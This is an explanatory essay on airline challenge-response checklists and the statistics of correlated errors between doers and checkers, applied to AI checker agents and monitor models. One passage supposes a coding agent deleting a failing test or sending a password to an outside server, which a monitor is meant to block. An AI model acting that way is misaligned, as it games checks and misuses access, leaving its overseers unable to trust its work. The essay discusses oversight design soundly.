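# Challenge-response checklists: how two pilots check each other, and whether AI checker agents can do the same

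## Background: cockpit roles, checklists and AI agents

A challenge-response checklist is a short list of cockpit settings that two airline pilots go through together after setting up the aircraft. One pilot reads an item aloud, and the other looks at the setting and states its condition. For example, before landing, one pilot reads "Landing gear?" and the other replies "Down, three green." The wording comes from Ask the Pilot's *Checked, Set, Roger* (2015), airline pilot Patrick Smith's account of the routine. "Down" refers to the lever that lowers the wheels, and "three green" to the lights that show the wheels are down and locked, usually one for each leg of the landing gear.

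The reply covers two errors. A pilot may have forgotten to move the lever, perhaps because a radio call came at the wrong moment. Or a pilot moved the lever but one leg failed to lock, in which case the lever and the lights don't match. For the flaps, the panels that extend from the wing for slow flight, the pilot also compares what the crew commanded with what the aircraft did. The reply "thirty-five, thirty-five" means that the handle is at 35 degrees and the gauge shows the flaps have reached 35 degrees.

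Forgetting to lower the landing gear is a familiar enough mistake that Transport Canada tells pilots of aircraft with retractable gear to confirm "down and locked" at least three times. Airlines can have a second pilot check too. *Standard Operating Procedures and Pilot Monitoring Duties for Flight Deck Crewmembers* (2017), from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), recommends that both pilots confirm the landing gear and flaps when these appear on the before-landing checklist. It defines a checklist as a tool for reducing the crew's errors in configuring the aircraft.

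*Human Factors of Flight-Deck Checklists* (Degani and Wiener, 1990), a study for NASA based on cockpit observation, interviews and accident reports, lists eight objectives for a checklist. They range from helping pilots recall the steps to giving managers and regulators some control over how crews work. Most of these would make sense for a pilot flying alone, but mutual supervision needs a second person in the cockpit.

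### Two ranks and two tasks

On an airliner, the captain has final authority and the first officer is second in command. US regulations, published online as the eCFR, require at least two pilots on airline flights and require the airline to designate one as pilot in command and the other as second in command. Under the eCFR's *Subpart T—Flight Operations*, the captain, as pilot in command, has full control and authority over the other crewmembers and their duties during flight time, "without limitation".

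The pilots also divide the work into two tasks. The pilot flying controls the aircraft's path. The pilot monitoring watches the state of the aircraft and its systems, calls out deviations from the intended path, and steps in if necessary. Under the FAA guidance, the pilot flying stays engaged in flying even when the autopilot is on, and hands over control before taking up anything distracting. To hand over control, one pilot assigns the task aloud and the other accepts it aloud.

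Older manuals called the pilot monitoring the "pilot not flying". The FAA's *AC 120-71A* (2003), an earlier version of the same guidance, dropped that term because it didn't reflect what research on crews and accident data had shown about how much depends on the second pilot's monitoring. Monitoring has since become a legal duty under section 121.544 of the eCFR, which requires any pilot who sits at the controls without flying to carry out the monitoring duties in the airline's manual.

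That rule does not specify rank, and in practice pilots take turns flying. The captain monitors when the first officer flies, but when the captain flies, the first officer has to monitor and, if necessary, correct the person in command of the crew. In an emergency, the captain may hand the flying to the first officer, regardless of whose turn it was, so that the captain can work on the fault.

Who reads the checklist depends on rank on the ground and on task in the air. According to Ask the Pilot, the first officer usually reads it on the ground, and whichever pilot is not flying reads it in the air. The FAA guidance has a similar pattern for the call that starts the checklist, which usually comes from the pilot in command on the ground and from the pilot flying in the air. Either the captain or the first officer can therefore be the checker, so a description of who checks whom needs to include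 both task and rank.

### Normal and emergency checklists

Pilots use normal checklists on every flight. The lists usually fit on a single card, which may hold as many as a dozen for phases such as engine start, taxi, takeoff and landing. Most have five or ten items and take a few seconds, though the list before departure can run to thirty or more. Before the pilots read a checklist, each runs through a flow, a memorised sequence for setting switches and controls. The switches should then already be in the right place, and the pilots use the checklist to verify the more critical settings.

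Pilots call the checklists for emergencies and lesser malfunctions "non-normal". These are kept in a thick book called the Quick Reference Handbook, which covers hundreds of situations, from the failure of a minor component to a landing on the ocean. Smith calls them "do lists", because the pilot takes each step only when reaching it on the list. In a few urgent cases, the crew first does some steps from memory and opens the book once the situation is stable. Both pilots must verify the most serious actions, such as shutting down an engine.

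The two kinds of list have much in common, and Degani and Wiener thought the main difference was how often pilots use them. Pilots rarely use an emergency list, and they know that misusing it can turn a manageable fault into an accident. They are not always as wary of misusing the normal list. A crew on short routes may run the normal checklists three to ten times a day, nearly always with nothing wrong. The FAA guidance notes that people find it hard to keep watching for errors that seldom occur. Most of what follows concerns the normal checklist, because that is where a second person rechecks work already done.

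In the US, Section 121.315 of the eCFR requires an airline to have an approved cockpit check procedure for each type of aircraft, and requires the crew to follow it. The procedure must include every safety check the crew has to make before engine start, takeoff and landing, and in emergencies involving the engines or other systems. It must be easy to use in the cockpit and designed so that pilots do not have to rely on memory for the items.

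The section does not mention reading the checklist aloud or having a second pilot answer. Other rules require two pilots in the cockpit and require one of them to monitor, but challenge and response comes from airline manuals and non-mandatory FAA guidance. An airline could satisfy the section's wording on memory with a list that tells a pilot what to do next. Using the list for a double check is a choice, and its value depends on what the second pilot adds.

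### What the second check adds

In engineering, redundancy means having a backup that can do a part's job if that part fails. Degani and Wiener found two forms of it in the challenge-response checklist. Configuration redundancy comes from setting up the aircraft and then checking the setup against the list. Mutual redundancy comes from two people supervising each other while they run the list, so a pilot flying alone can have only configuration redundancy.

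A second check helps to the extent that it fails on different occasions from the first. If two pilots each miss one wrong setting in a hundred and always miss the same ones, the pair still misses one in a hundred, but if they never miss the same one, the pair catches them all. Real crews fall somewhere in between, and the pilots' individual error rates are not enough to work out where.

Suppose a radio message distracts the pilot flying, who forgets to call for the landing gear. The other pilot's printed card still lists "landing gear", because one person's memory lapse doesn't affect the card, so the check has a good chance of catching the mistake. Now suppose both pilots have made several hundred landings, and the gear lights were green at this point in every one. The FAA guidance warns that crewmembers "may see what they expect to see" instead of what is there. Two pilots with the same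 habit can look at the same dark light and both say "three green", and in that case the second pilot's check adds no protection.

Repeating a check has the same weakness. Three confirmations by one pilot will probably catch a slip of attention, because the slip is unlikely to last through all three, but they will do little for a pilot who has misunderstood what the lights mean. When a reader of Ask the Pilot asked how often pilots answer with what they expect to see, Smith conceded that it had happened and pointed to the warning systems that back up the most critical tasks. A warning horn can also fail, but a pilot's habit of seeing green lights does not cause the failure.

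Aircraft manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot fly alone during cruise while the other sleeps, which has raised the question of what the second pilot contributes. European rules currently require two pilots on all commercial jets and on any commercial aircraft with more than nine passenger seats, according to *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025), written for a research project that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) managed. EASA concluded that the research could not sufficiently show that one pilot flying alone in a present-day cockpit would be as safe as a two-pilot crew.

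Cross-checks are one of the agency's five main concerns. The other four are about the human body: incapacitation, fatigue, grogginess after sleep, and physiological needs. Much of the case for a second pilot is therefore about having a backup. The finding is also fairly weak evidence about checklists, because it concerns cruise, and under the proposal both pilots would be on duty for the landing. Rutten and colleagues give one example of a lost cross-check. If a relief crew is resting, two pilots on duty can discuss whether to wake a colleague early, but a single pilot has to decide alone. They add that this already happens when one of two pilots takes a permitted nap.

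### Language models, agents and their checkers

Software developers now face a similar choice about whether to add a second checker, and what kind. To illustrate the terms, suppose a program handles dates wrongly and somebody wants it fixed.

A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to continue any text it receives in a fitting way. Given the faulty date function and a request to correct it, the model writes a new version.

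An agent is a language model with access to tools, running in a loop so that the result of one action informs the next. A coding agent, for example, can open a file, change a function, run the program's tests, read the error messages and try again until it reports that the job is finished. The doer is the agent or pilot whose work is being checked.

The context is everything the model is given as input when it produces its next words. *Context Engineering for Coding Agents* (2026) quotes Bharani Subramaniam, who describes managing the context as "curating what the model sees". The context grows as the agent works. In *Context engineering*, a guide on the developer site of the AI company Anthropic, Isabella He (2026) lists tool results, the model's own reasoning and the user's messages among the things that accumulate. In the date repair, the context would hold the request, the contents of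 the file, the test results and perhaps an early remark by the agent that the fault must lie in the time zones. Even if that remark is wrong, it stays in the context, and later steps may build on it.

A checker agent's job is to judge whether another agent's work is correct. It might receive the original request and the repaired function, test the function on awkward dates such as 29 February, and then accept or reject the repair.

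A monitor model watches an agent's actions and flags or blocks those it judges harmful or unauthorised. If the coding agent tried to delete the failing test or send a password to an outside server, the monitor should stop the command.

Checking an agent's output is a different job from checking its conduct. An agent may write a correct date function but use a password without permission, or it may follow every rule and still get leap years wrong. In the cockpit, the pilot monitoring is responsible for both, tracking the aircraft's state and the other pilot's actions. Among AI agents, no regulation makes one the captain, so whoever builds the system decides whether a checker's rejection stops the work or is only logged.

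The larger difference is that two AI agents can be much more alike than two pilots. Two pilots may share an airline, a training course and a set of habits, but each has a separate memory and separate eyes, and each can look at the lights without asking the other what they show. A checker agent can be the same language model as the doer, started a second time. It can also receive the doer's whole context, including the mistaken remark about time zones, and it may never run the program. Developers can instead choose a different model, withhold the conversation, or have the checker run its own tests. Experiments are needed to show whether these changes make the two agents fail on different occasions.

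## How a challenge-response checklist is run

Before takeoff, the pilots have to extend the flaps to the setting needed for that flight. The setting depends on the aircraft's weight, the runway length and other conditions, and the pilots usually work it out before they start to taxi. To check the flaps, they compare the required setting with the position of the lever and the reading on the gauge.

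### One pass through the list

The crew sets the flaps before starting the checklist, either during the flow or on a spoken command. In an example from the Flight Safety Foundation's article *Checklists* (1991), the pilot flying calls "Flaps 20", and the other pilot repeats the words and moves the lever. The FAA guidance recommends a command and an acknowledgement for every change in configuration. It also advises airlines to use an event in the flight, rather than the checklist, to prompt the change. For example, the crew might lower the landing gear when the aircraft reaches the radio beam that leads down to the runway.

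One pilot then calls for the checklist by name. On the ground this is usually the captain, and in the air it is usually the pilot flying. Because that pilot has to remember to make the call, the FAA guidance recommends linking it to an event that is hard to miss, such as reaching a point 2,000 feet before the line where aircraft wait to enter the runway. Crews who may run the list at any time during taxi are more likely to start late and rush, or to forget it. A briefing note from the Flight Safety Foundation (2000) encourages the other pilot to suggest the checklist when the pilot flying fails to call for it.

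The other pilot takes the card and reads out the first item, which is the challenge. For the flaps, the challenge is just the word "Flaps".

The pilot who will answer should now compare the lever and the gauge with the required setting, and the pilot holding the card should look up and do the same. The first pilot then responds aloud. On a Boeing 727 the response could be "fifteen, fifteen, green light", an example from *Cockpit Checklists*, a later journal version of Degani and Wiener's study. The numbers are again for the lever and the gauge, and the green light shows that the slats, panels on the front edge of the wing, have extended too.

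Under the Flight Safety Foundation note's rules, the responding pilot answers only after checking the setting. If the aircraft cannot reach the required configuration, that pilot states the actual one. The pilot reading the checklist waits for the answer and checks that it is true before going on to the next item.

Degani and Wiener thought "challenge-verification-response" would be a more accurate name, because the check comes between the challenge and the response. The usual name covers only the spoken parts. A cockpit recording would contain the same words whether or not either pilot had looked at the flaps.

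Airlines that use challenge and response also differ in whether the reader checks each item too. In Degani and Wiener's description, both pilots verify every item. The FAA guidance describes several variations, in which the reader may verify the item or simply go on to the next one, and may or may not point at the control or reply. It recommends that both pilots verify critical items, such as the flaps before takeoff. The Flight Safety Foundation's *Studies Suggest Methods for Optimizing Checklist Design and Crew Performance* (1995) reports that some airlines require both pilots to confirm every item.

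Even when both pilots take part, they can leave out one of the comparisons. Degani and Wiener quote a crew's account from NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects voluntary incident reports from pilots. The day was hot and the aircraft was close to its maximum weight, so the pilots worked out that they needed flaps 5 instead of their usual flaps 1, and both acknowledged this. They then set their speeds and the flaps for flaps 1, and confirmed "flaps 1" on the takeoff checklist. Halfway through the takeoff run, one of them noticed and moved the lever to 5. The checklist answer had matched the actual flap setting, but neither pilot had compared that setting with the one they had worked out earlier.

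After the last item, the reader announces that the checklist is complete. The FAA guidance, like Degani and Wiener, recommends printing this call as the last line of the list. A pilot who has been talking on the radio may have no other reliable sign that the list is finished.

### What remains of the two redundancies in each variant

A checklist can list the steps of a procedure and confirm that the crew has completed them, according to *Aircraft checklists* (2024), guidance from the Australian aviation regulator CASA. In challenge-response, the crew completes the steps from memory, then uses the list to confirm them. In a do-list, the crew carries out and confirms the steps in a single reading. For example, one pilot calls "flaps", and the other moves the lever and announces the new setting.

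The do-list keeps two people involved but gives up configuration redundancy, because the crew doesn't check each item again after setting it. If the reader skips the flaps after a radio call interrupts the list, the flaps stay where they were, and nothing later in the procedure brings the crew back to them. In challenge-response, the crew would have to miss the flaps twice, once when setting up the aircraft and once on the list.

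Some airlines use challenge-response for most checklists and a do-list for a few, typically engine start, after takeoff and shutdown. Degani and Wiener found that most airlines preferred either challenge-response alone or this combination.

Another variant appeared when airliners stopped carrying a flight engineer as the third crew member. The engineer used to read much of the checklist. He or she sat behind the pilots, could reach most system controls, and was less busy than they were with taxiing and the radio. In two-pilot cockpits, several airlines began to let the pilot who was not at the controls read and answer the checklist alone during some parts of the flight. That pilot can still catch a slip made during the flow, but nobody else checks the answers.

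| Method | What the pilots do | Configuration redundancy | Mutual redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenge-response | Set up from memory, then one reads and the other verifies and answers | Yes | Yes, if both look |
| Do-list | One reads, and the other sets the item and announces it | No | Yes, if the reader also looks |
| Combined | Challenge-response for most lists, do-list for a few | Only on the challenge-response lists | Yes, if both look |
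| One pilot alone | The same pilot reads and answers | Yes, if the setup came first | No |

A checklist can lose both redundancies if one pilot runs it alone and uses it to do the steps rather than to check them. In 1983, both engines of a Republic Airlines MD-82 stopped at 35,000 feet because the wing tanks were empty, although the centre tank held enough fuel to finish the flight. The airline had the pilot not flying run the climb checklist alone, and that list included switching on the centre tank's pumps. The captain had called for the list earlier than usual, and the first officer was interrupted partway through by the flaps and a radio change. The first officer later wrote that the pump switches may have stayed off. No other pilot was following the list, and no later list included the pumps. The crew restarted the engines at about 12,000 feet and diverted to Las Vegas.

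### Which method the FAA recommends

FAA Order 8900.1, which instructs the agency's inspectors, uses different names for these methods. Albright quotes it in *Checklist Philosophy* (2018), a guide for pilots. In the order, "do-verify" means setting up the aircraft from memory and then verifying each item from the list, which Degani and Wiener call challenge-response. "Challenge-do-verify" means that one pilot reads each item before the other acts on it, as in a do-list. However, many pilots say "challenge/response" when they mean challenge-do-verify, according to the BCA magazine article *Checklist Discipline* (2018).

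Inspectors may approve either method for normal checklists, but they should not accept do-verify for checklists covering emergencies and other malfunctions unless the airline has substantial evidence that it works. The order's reasons are that crews seldom use these lists and know them less well, that many of the procedures do not suit a memorised flow, and that confirming each step with a second person helps pilots under stress. *Cockpit Checklist Fundementals* (2023), a brief from the aviation safety company PRISM, gives this rule as the FAA's current position.

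The FAA guidance for airlines, which the agency still lists as active, describes a flow followed by a checklist as the usual way to carry out normal procedures. The two documents are compatible.

The FAA's order and Degani and Wiener disagree, however, about which method is more likely to miss an item. According to the order, do-verify is riskier. Degani and Wiener saw more danger in the do-list, where an omission can easily go unnoticed after an interruption. The two sources focus on different errors. Pilots using do-verify probably make more mistakes at first because they work from memory, without a prompt for each step, but they check the items afterward, which pilots using a do-list do not. Do-verify therefore misses fewer items if crews verify carefully enough to make up for the extra mistakes.

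Albright timed both methods on one list in a Gulfstream IV business jet. Do-verify, in which the crew completes a flow and then reads the list, took 3 minutes 14 seconds on average, with occasional mistakes. Challenge-do-verify took 2 minutes 55 seconds, with rare mistakes. This is weak evidence against do-verify as a method, because Albright gives no counts of the mistakes and the crews barely verified the flow. The pilot flying usually answered without looking, and the other pilot was too busy reading to look. Albright also concludes that nearly every checklist should use challenge-do-verify, but the order he quotes lets airlines choose the method for normal lists.

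### Answers, order and interruptions

Much of a checklist's design is meant to make it harder to answer without looking. A pilot can easily say "Flaps, set" from habit, and that gives the other pilot no value to compare with the gauge. If the response is "fifteen", the other pilot can check the number and notice if it is wrong. Degani and Wiener and the FAA guidance both recommend answering with the actual value or status wherever possible.

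Degani and Wiener quote a pilot whose crew, late at night, had left the speed markers at the values for landing. When the checklist reached airspeed, the pilot looked at the instruments, saw markers that looked normal and answered "checked and set". The crew noticed the error only during the takeoff run. The pilot argued afterwards that saying the numbers takes no longer than saying "checked and set". Pilots can still recite a number from habit, as a Boeing 727 crew apparently did before a takeoff that ended in a crash. Degani and Wiener also recommend touching or pointing at each control, because the hand helps keep the eyes on the right instrument.

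The principles for ordering checklist items can conflict. A list that follows the layout of the cockpit is easier to learn, and pilots are less likely to lose their place in it. But the order should also fit what is happening outside the aircraft, such as fueling. A crew member at one airline's Denver base estimated that about three-quarters of departures there did not yet have the required fuel on board when the crew finished the preflight checklist. On one of these flights, the crew put off the fuel item and then forgot it. About ten minutes after takeoff, they discovered that they had left without the required fuel and returned to Denver for more.

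The most critical items should come near the beginning, because the pilot calls for the list at a quiet moment and an interruption becomes more likely as time passes. In their journal article, Degani and Wiener give this principle priority in most conflicts with the others. Flaps are hard to place, however. A change of runway can make the setting wrong after an early check, while a late check may come when the crew is hurrying onto the runway. Degani and Wiener recommend checking the flaps and a very few other critical items twice, and they acknowledge that this conflicts with their advice to keep lists short.

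A paper card doesn't show where the crew stopped. The Flight Safety Foundation note recommends that the pilot flying call "hold checklist at" and name the item. When the crew is ready again, one of them calls "resume checklist at" and they repeat the last completed item. Pilots told Degani and Wiener that they very rarely used the hold call. Many instead kept a thumb on the current line, which works only while that hand is free. One US airline made its crews restart the list after any hold, which is practical only if the list is short. The FAA guidance recommends restarting the relevant section whenever the crew is unsure where they were.

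Marking finished items could considerably reduce errors. Degani and Wiener cite Swain and Guttman (1983), who estimated that in nuclear power plants the chance of an error on each item was one in a hundred without a way to tick items off and three in a thousand with one. These figures may not apply to a cockpit, where the lists are shorter and a second person is listening.

### Lists that sense the setting

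An electronic checklist can keep the crew's place by changing the colour of finished items and holding skipped ones for later. Some also sense the state of the aircraft. When Degani and Wiener wrote, the Airbus A320 already displayed the critical items for takeoff and landing on a screen and cleared each one when its sensors showed that the crew had done it. The other normal checklists were still on paper. In a 1982 simulator experiment that they describe, crews made significantly fewer errors with a sensing checklist than with a paper one, though they were significantly faster with paper.

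Position sensors help most when a pilot sees the expected setting instead of the real one, because expectations don't affect a sensor. But a flap sensor measures only the flaps' position. To check whether that position is right for the aircraft's weight and the runway, the computer also needs the required setting, which the pilots may have calculated wrongly.

Pilots can also misunderstand what the screen will show. On one flight out of San Diego, the tower passed on a report that the aircraft seemed to have a hatch open. The crew recalled the computer's messages, which listed two open doors. One pilot had cleared the screen before engine start, as training required, and believed that any messages that still applied would come back automatically. An informal survey of colleagues suggested that others believed the same. The computer had correctly detected the open doors, but a second pilot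 with the same training might not have thought to recall the messages either.

### How long the list should be

Once a computer can report an unfinished item, an airline has to decide whether the pilots should check it as well. Degani and Wiener compared two airlines' checklists for the Boeing 757, from engine start to just before takeoff. Excluding a few airline-specific items, one list had 50 items and the other had 13.

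Boeing favoured short checklists. Its 757 manual limited normal checklists to steps whose omission would directly harm normal operation, and left out anything the aircraft's alerting system would announce. Airlines that kept longer lists answered that computers can fail too, and they could point to two crashes in which the takeoff warning had not worked. FAA documents also differ on this. The agency's guidance for airlines recommends that both pilots confirm the landing gear and flaps before landing, but the order that Albright quotes describes this as less critical on large airliners because they have several warning systems.

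A long checklist may lose the crew's attention, so that they skip it or run it badly. But a short one will miss any error in a setting it leaves out, so if the purpose is to verify the configuration, it seems logical to include every item that matters. One airline's DC-9 checklists had 81 items between engine start and takeoff. Its pilots, who might fly several short trips a day, said they were concerned about poor checklist discipline. Pilots on long routes minded long lists less, since they run them only once or twice a day and may have nowhere to land if they forget something.

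Swain and Guttman's estimate can be used to compare long and short checklists. Suppose a crew misses one item in a hundred, however long the list is, and the misses are unrelated. The crew will miss at least one item on about two flights in five with a 50-item list, and on about one flight in eight with a 13-item list. But the chance of missing the flaps item is one in a hundred with either list, and the long list covers far more of the aircraft, so on these assumptions it is better. To show that a short list makes crews less likely to miss the flaps, its supporters need evidence that the chance of missing any given item rises as the list grows. Swain and Guttman thought this might happen, and many pilots complained to Degani and Wiener of accidentally skipping items on long lists. Neither source measures how quickly the risk rises, so we can't tell from these figures whether 50 items are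 too many.

A very short list also has a drawback, because pilots can memorise it. Degani and Wiener thought this was partly why some 757 crews they watched left the card in its slot.

There is more pressure to add checklist items than to remove them. After crews at one airline had twice landed a 757 with flight attendants still standing in the aisle, the FAA's inspector added an item to the before-landing checklist that required the pilots to switch on the "no smoking" sign, which warned the cabin to prepare for landing. The sign had previously come on automatically with the landing gear, so the change gave the pilots another task during a busy part of the flight. Degani and Wiener note that a minimal list is hard to defend after an accident involving an item it left out.

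The FAA guidance offers a partial solution, which is to check one item that can be right only if a whole group of steps was done correctly. If all the engine readings are normal, for example, the crew must have completed the start sequence correctly, so the list does not need to repeat each step. The flaps still need their own line, because a crew can start the engines and taxi to the runway without extending them.

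## How much a second check is worth when errors are shared

Suppose a crew sets the flaps wrongly on one flight in a hundred, and the checklist fails to catch the mistake one time in ten. The aircraft then starts its takeoff run with the wrong flaps on one flight in a thousand. These numbers are only an illustration, but the multiplication works for any doer and checker. The chance that an error survives the check is

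p × m

where p is the chance that the doer makes an error, and m is the chance that the checker misses the error, given that the doer has made it.

An airline could estimate m by planting wrong settings in a simulator and counting how many of them pilots miss, but the estimate is accurate only if the planted errors are as hard to notice as the ones crews really make. On a real flight, a pilot may set the flaps wrong because it is late at night and the gauge is badly lit. The checking pilot is then just as tired and has to read the same gauge.

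Multiplying two pilots' error rates gives the chance that both will fail on an item only if their failures are independent. In that case, if each pilot gets one item in a hundred wrong, both should get the same item wrong one time in 10,000. *Procedures for Treating Common Cause Failures in Safety and Reliability Studies* (1989), a guide for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, defines two events as independent if the chance of both happening equals the product of their separate chances. Learning of the doer's error should then not change your estimate of whether the checker will fail too. If they fail on the same items more often than the product implies, their errors are correlated.

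### When some items are harder than others

Two people can make correlated errors without speaking to each other, just because some items are harder than others. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed this for computer programs in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*. They studied N-version programming, in which several teams separately write the same program, a computer runs all the versions, and the majority answer is used.

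They illustrate the point with two coins. Under one condition each coin lands tails 40% of the time, and under another 60%. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails on 26% of tosses (the average of 0.4² and 0.6²) rather than 25%. Neither coin affects the other, but a tail on the first makes the 60% condition more likely, and so makes a tail on the second more likely too.

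The general result follows in the same way. Let θ be the chance that a person fails on a particular item, and assume that it is the same for both people. On that item, both fail with probability θ². Across all items, the chance of joint failure is the average of θ², written E[θ²]. The variance of θ, which measures how much difficulty varies, is by definition E[θ²] − (E[θ])², so

E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

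The first term on the right is the product of the averages. The second is the amount by which that product is too low, and it is zero only if every item is equally hard.

Suppose 90% of items are easy, with θ = 0.001, and 10% are hard, with θ = 0.2.

| Items | Share of all items | θ | Contribution to one person's failures | Contribution to joint failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.9 | 0.001 | 0.0009 | 0.0000009 |
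| Hard | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.004 |
| All | 1 | | 0.0209 | 0.0040009 |

On average, each person fails on 0.0209 of the items, or about 1 in 48. Both fail on the same item about 1 time in 250, which is more often than the 1 in 2,300 that squaring the average gives. The check therefore cuts errors about fivefold, not 48-fold, because about 96% of the doer's errors are on hard items, where the checker misses one in five. The checker fails on 2% of all items, but m, the share of the doer's errors that the checker misses, is 19%.

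A third person who has trouble with the same items would lower the joint failure rate to about 1 in 1,250, whereas multiplying the average failure rates would give 1 in 110,000. With only two people, each failing on one hard item in ten instead of one in five, both would fail on about 1 item in 1,000. Design changes such as answering with the flap angle instead of "set" may therefore be worth almost as much as another checker, if they help with the items people find hard.

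Eckhardt and Lee had no data on how difficulty varies in real software, so they tried several assumed distributions. In one of them, the average program failed on about 2 inputs in 10,000, and no input caused more than a tenth of programs to fail. A majority vote among five programs cut the failure rate by a factor of about 100. If the programs had failed independently, the factor would have been more than 100,000.

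Majority voting can also make errors more likely. If 60% of programmers get a certain input wrong, a majority of three gets it wrong 65% of the time, and larger groups are wrong even more often. This cannot happen when any one checker can stop the work. An extra checker can then only catch more errors, though it will also raise more false alarms.

The model fits a doer and checker less well than it fits two programmers. Setting the flaps and noticing that they are wrong are different tasks, and may not be hard on the same occasions. The programmers also work without seeing each other's answers, but a pilot who hears "fifteen" before looking at the gauge may be more likely to see fifteen, which would raise m further. The formula leaves this out, so it may still overestimate the benefit of people checking each other's work.

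### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

John Knight at the University of Virginia and Nancy Leveson at the University of California, Irvine, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) describes how 27 students at the two universities each wrote a program from the same specification. The program had to read simulated radar echoes and decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. The researchers told the students not to discuss the project with one another.

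Each program first had to pass 200 random tests. Every program got a different set, so that the tests would not remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 programs on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a program that had already been tested several million times.

Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the tests. Given their individual failure rates, two or more programs would have failed on about 127 of the same tests if their failures had been independent. This happened on 1,255 tests, a difference far too large to be due to chance. On two of those tests, eight programs failed at once.

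An average can be misleading about individual pairs. Program 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 of the million tests. Program 20, from California, failed on only 936, fewer than one in a thousand, but these included all 323 that program 8 failed, so m was 1 for this pair. Program 22 would have been a much better backup for program 8. It was the least reliable program, with 9,656 failures, but it failed on only 36 of those 323 tests.

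Programs that contain the same mistake do not always fail on the same tests. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles, which is false when the computer rounds the numbers. This fault caused between 71 and 206 failures in each of their programs, but on only eight tests did it cause more than one program to fail. In another case, more than one programmer overlooked one of the ways in which three points can lie on a straight line. One of the resulting programs failed 231 times, and another failed 37 times, always on tests that the first also failed. Measuring how much two checkers overlap therefore requires counting the items on which both fail, not just listing their misconceptions.

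Redundancy still reduced failures substantially. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson give an average failure rate of 7 in 10,000 for single programs and 4 in 100,000 for groups of three that voted. If the programs had failed independently, the rate for groups would have been about 1 in a million. In *Modelling software design diversity*, a 2001 survey of this research, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini add that some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

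Knight and Leveson wrote the reply nearly five years after first presenting their result, mainly to answer Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading proponent of N-version programming, and three former students. The critics argued that the experiment had measured casual classroom programming. They said that the problem was small, the specification was only six pages long, and 200 tests were too few. They also argued that a rigorous development process would have removed most of the faults before the programs were accepted, and that UCLA's own experiments had found very few identical faults.

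Knight and Leveson answered that the students had tested their programs themselves before the 200 acceptance tests, and that these programs failed less often than the programs in the UCLA experiments with published failure rates. UCLA had counted identical faults and had not tested whether failures coincided. Its 64-page specification also prescribed algorithms, which left the programmers less room to differ. The strongest part of the reply is a repetition of the experiment by a NASA group that included one of the critics, John Kelly. *An Experimental Evaluation of Software Redundancy as a Strategy for Improving Reliability* describes that experiment, which used 20 programs developed by a method close to UCLA's and also found that failures were not independent.

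Knight and Leveson were criticized for counting a joint failure whenever two programs were both wrong, even if their answers differed. They replied that a system has to deliver a correct result, which it cannot do if all its versions are wrong. The criticism matters more for a doer and checker, who can tell there is a problem if they arrive at different wrong answers. The count of 1,255 may therefore overstate how many errors a comparison would have missed. Both experiments also used small programs, so we cannot infer from them how large the overlap will be elsewhere.

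For years, writing several versions of the same program was too expensive for most purposes. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have begun experimenting with it again because language models have made programs cheap to write. This makes it important to know how much the models' errors overlap.

### Checkers who find different things hard

Program 22 was a good backup for program 8 because it mostly failed on other inputs. Littlewood and Miller, in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989), extended Eckhardt and Lee's model to cover such cases. They let two development methods, A and B, have different difficulties on each item. The chance of joint failure is then

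E[θ_A × θ_B] = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The last term, the covariance, is positive if items that are hard for A tend to be hard for B too. If A's hard items tend to be easy for B, the covariance is negative, and the pair does better than two independent checkers would.

In the earlier example, the doer fails on one in five hard items and one in a thousand easy items. The table pairs that doer with each of four checkers.

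| Checker | Average failure rate | Joint failures |
|---|---|---|
| Finds the same tenth of items hard | 2.1% | 1 in 250 |
| Shares half of the doer's hard items | 2.1% | 1 in 500 |
| Finds a completely different tenth hard | 2.1% | 1 in 25,000 |
| Fails equally often on every item | 5% | 1 in 960 |

If half of the items the checker finds hard are ones the doer doesn't, joint failures fall only by half, because nearly all of them still happen on the items both find hard. The last checker fails more than twice as often as the others on average, but it produces fewer joint failures than the first two because its failures are independent of the doer's.

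Giving up reliability to make a checker more different makes sense only up to a point. If the last checker failed on more than 19% of items, it would be worse than the first one. Littlewood and colleagues make the same point about software. A manager who picks a very different but much weaker method for the second version may end up with a worse pair than one who uses the better method twice.

They also doubt that anyone can count on a negative covariance. Littlewood and Miller calculated the correlation from Knight and Leveson's data and found it positive. It was negative in another experiment, in which researchers deliberately seeded programs with errors, but Littlewood and colleagues call that case rather contrived. Using different methods is still sensible, since some difference in difficulty is better than none, but one would have to measure the pair before claiming independence.

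That takes a lot of data. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that 99% confidence that a system fails no more than once in 1,000 uses requires about 4,600 uses without a failure. For once in 10,000, it requires about 46,000. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the reliability life-critical software needs.

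### Failures with a single cause

Engineers at nuclear plants have a simpler method for cases where they have little data. In the beta-factor model, described in the NRC guide, a component fails with total probability Q. A fraction β of those failures comes from a common cause that disables every component in the group, and the rest are independent. For two components, the chance that both fail is approximately

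βQ + ((1 − β)Q)²

If Q is one in a hundred and β is one in ten, both components fail about once in 925 uses, compared with once in 10,000 if their failures were independent. Almost all of these double failures come from the common cause. A third component would hardly help, because the common cause alone (βQ) would still make all three fail once in a thousand uses.

In the cockpit, a wrong takeoff calculation can be a common cause of failure in both pilots' checks. A third pilot who compared the lever and the gauge with the same wrong figure would miss the error too. To catch it, someone would need to repeat the calculation from the aircraft's weight and the runway data.

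The guide acknowledges that in real plants a common cause does not always disable every component. It finds the model reasonably accurate for groups of up to three or four components and too pessimistic for larger ones. According to a more recent NRC handbook, plants' risk models now typically use methods that allow for partial failures, but the beta factor can still be useful when data are scarce.

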